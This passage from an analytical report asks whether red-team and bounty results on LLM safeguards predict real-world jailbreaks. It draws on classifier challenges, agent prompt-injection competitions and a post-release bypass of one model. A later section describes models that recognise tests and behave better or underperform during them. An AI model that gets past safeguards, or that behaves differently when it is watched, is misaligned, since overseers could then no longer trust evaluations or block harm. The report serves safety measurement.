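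A deployer can make a ranking more useful by comparing each system's worst result across several kinds of attack. In Guo and colleagues' data, the average attack success rate in a model's worst category, out of eight, was 37.5% for GPT-OSS and between 51% and 63% for the other four models. By this measure, GPT-OSS is the most robust of the five even against an attacker who can choose the category. That attacker could still succeed more than 37.5% of the time, because some mechanisms within a category work better than its average, and a category outside these eight might work better still.

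## Evidence from public competitions, bug bounties and real use

Some attack results come from people the evaluators didn't pick: contestants in public challenges, researchers who report weaknesses for a reward (a bug bounty), and users after release. For a few systems, we can compare an early red-team result with a later public one.

### A classifier defence before and after a public challenge

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check a language model's prompts and answers and block content such as instructions for chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two rounds of attacks by outsiders. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody won the prize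 of up to $15,000.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more permissive version. In an automated test, 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against it, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. After two days, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answered and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

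The two results are compatible. No successes among 183 participants gives a 95% upper limit of 1.6% on the success rate per participant. The public rate was below that limit, at one in 339, or 0.3%, although the defence still failed within a week. At the public rate, there is a 58% chance that all 183 participants would fail. This is only a rough test of transfer, because both the classifiers and the questions had changed.

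What gets counted matters here too. When Anthropic announced the first result, the programmer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Partial success was common in the public challenge. Anthropic's chart shows that 339 people passed the first question. This is also the total number of participants, so the total apparently excludes anyone who did not pass that question.

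Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers.

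### Stronger classifiers and stronger attackers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later bounties at Anthropic. The last-generation system checked prompts and answers separately. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with its prompt. The two-stage system uses a low-compute classifier to select exchanges for closer checking. The production system replaces that classifier with a linear one that reads the model's internal activations.

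In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of the eight target questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak does this for all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
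| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but the evidence that it is the strongest is weak. If it were as easy to break as the last-generation system, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing at most one. This calculation assumes that queries are independent, but each participant builds on earlier tries. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between bounties.

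The two-stage system is the clearest case of a good bounty result that didn't hold against stronger attackers. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The participants were evidently weaker attackers than these experts, so a limit based on the participants' failures doesn't cover the experts' attacks.

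### Public competitions against AI agents

Two large competitions on Gray Swan's online platform tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a code editor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first, which ran for a month in spring 2025. Dziemian and colleagues describe the second, which lasted three weeks.

| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* |
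|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In both competitions, a little over 3% of attempts succeeded. But in the 2025 competition, every model eventually failed on every kind of prohibited behaviour. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. One attack per behaviour produced violations in 20% to 60% of behaviours, and ten raised that to nearly 100% for most models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, hadn't been in the competition. So an attacker who can reuse other people's successful attacks does far better than the average contestant, even against a model they weren't developed on.

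The 2026 competition tested indirect prompt injection. Contestants had to make an agent take a harmful action without any sign of it in the final reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues also re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the weakest, at 45% compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A red team that practises on weak models may therefore learn little about a strong one.

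For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Nothing suggests that contestants were running out of attacks, although some of the growth came from contestants reusing templates that had worked. One contestant's template accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

Under the rules, contestants could read the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, but an average over contestants of all skill levels can't bound the success rate of the best ones. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against reading the rates as measures of security in deployment, because contestants spread their effort unevenly over models and scenarios.

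### Claude Fable 5 before and after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to block dangerous help with cyberattacks. According to SC Media, the model's system card reports a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular, simpler tasks, and no universal jailbreak. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found nothing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of testing involving the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms, none of which found a universal jailbreak.

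Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, because every other model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often than before. It restored access on July 1.

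The results after release resembled those of the tests. People had found narrow jailbreaks, but no universal one was known by June 30. However, the public could use the model for only about three of those 21 days, so most of the evidence still came from invited experts.

How well the tests predicted the outcome also depends on how serious a jailbreak must be to count. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that compares what an attacker gains from a jailbreak with what other tools already offer. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond those tools, it gets the lowest rating regardless of other factors. Under this scale, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then, but would get the lowest rating today. The scale makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but when it is used to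 measure transfer, a system's measured failure rate can fall because competing models have improved.

Other outside reports are hard to compare with the earlier tests. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems, counted how many jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on successive Anthropic models: 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. It expects the Fable 5 count to rise because the suspension cut its testing short. Testing with old attacks may also overstate progress if developers have trained new models to resist them.

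Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that a researcher had publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only public information. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content. Such a review can include only the successful attacks that Anthropic's methods detect.

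### Who enters a contest, and who doesn't

Contestants differ from real attackers in ways that both raise and lower their success rates. Prize money attracts hundreds of people who would never otherwise attack a system, and the organisers give them a clear target and quick feedback and let them fail without losing their accounts. These conditions make contestants more likely to succeed than a typical criminal working alone.

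On the other hand, a contest usually rewards one particular kind of success, such as a single prompt that works on all eight questions, while a criminal may need an answer to only one. An unclaimed prize of $25,000 also doesn't show that no jailbreak exists, because anyone who could gain more by using or selling one has little reason to report it.

Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 in April 2026 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five questions about biological threats. OpenAI chose the participants, who had to keep their prompts and findings confidential under a non-disclosure agreement. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. The higher reward should attract more effort, but outsiders can't calculate a success rate unless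 OpenAI publishes the number of participants and the results.

### Ordinary traffic and attack traffic

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts differed from the real queries in meaning as well as vocabulary. On a neural network's measure of similarity in meaning, the benchmark prompts scored 0.19 against each other and 0.055 against the real queries.

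But deployment traffic mixes ordinary requests with attacks. If 0.1% of requests were attacks, a random sample of 9,089 would contain about nine, and the sample's average similarity to a benchmark would be almost the same whether those nine looked exactly like benchmark prompts or nothing like them. Kaur's result therefore describes ordinary requests, but a deployer worried about attackers needs to know about the attacks.

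Test results can carry over fairly well to ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the last-generation and exchange classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. On Anthropic's production traffic, they refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively, so WildChat predicted how often the filters would interrupt users to within a factor of three. Anthropic also ran the production system silently on live traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05%. These figures don't measure how many attacks got through, because a successful attack is one that the filter doesn't flag.

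### Models that behave differently in tests

The same request can have different outcomes in testing and in use if something else in the input differs, such as the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 without the system prompt used on the claude.ai website, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. It handled harmful requests better on the website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. A business that builds on the model with its own system prompt may not get the same benefit.

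A more troubling possibility is that a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. Suppose a model recognises a share $g$ of the test prompts and refuses all of those, but fails on a share $p$ of the others, as it does in real use. The measured failure rate is then

$$R_{\text{eval}} = (1 - g)\,p.$$

Finding no failures on 520 independent prompts limits $R_{\text{eval}}$ to 0.57%. But $p$ could still be as high as 5.7% if the model recognises nine tests in ten, and the result puts no limit on $p$ if the model recognises every test.

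More tests of the same kind don't solve this. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, and cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. All the test results then depend on that strategy, so together they can't provide more information about the model's safety than the strategy does. For example, if safe and unsafe models both refuse every request during a test, collecting more refusals doesn't help distinguish them.

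Any cue that reveals a test is part of the input $x$. The failure function stays the same, but $P_{\text{eval}}$ gives too much weight to inputs that look like tests. Testers can reduce the problem by working through the ordinary product, with real conversations and working tools. OpenAI's simulation of deployment used real conversations, but some of its tools behaved differently than they do in deployment. Whether the model recognizes a test may matter less for jailbreaks than for other failures, since an attacker's prompt can look as artificial as a tester's, and the model might refuse both.

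### Data for a direct estimate

To measure transfer directly, researchers would need the success rates of red-team campaigns before each release and of real attackers' campaigns afterwards, with the same definition of success. They would also need to know how long the campaigns lasted and when the developer changed the system. Without the dates of those changes, they couldn't tell whether a fall in the attackers' success rate came from the system that the red team tested or from a filter added later.

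Successful attacks are the hardest thing to count. If monitoring catches a share $c$ of successful attacks and has caught none, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of successes is about $3/c$. That is 6 if monitoring catches half of them and 60 if it catches one in twenty. A developer could estimate $c$ by having testers run working jailbreaks through ordinary accounts and counting how many raise an alarm. But the testers can use only jailbreaks they know about, and monitoring is probably better at catching those.

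Checking random conversations would avoid that bias but would take an enormous sample. If ten conversations in a million were successful attacks, a random sample of 10,000 would have a 90% chance of containing none.

Developers hold most of the relevant data. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. Bounty operators know how many people tried and failed. After the 2026 agent competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave the full set of attacks to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, and gave developers the attacks on their own models and on open ones. They published 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model.

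A government institute with access to several developers' records could therefore make the comparison without publishing any jailbreaks. It would need many releases, because a few successes are weak evidence that red-team limits are reliable. If attackers exceeded the limit after 30% of releases, there would still be a 34% chance that it held for three releases in a row. To show with 95% confidence that attackers exceed the limit after fewer than 5% of releases, the institute would need to see it hold for all of 59 independent releases.
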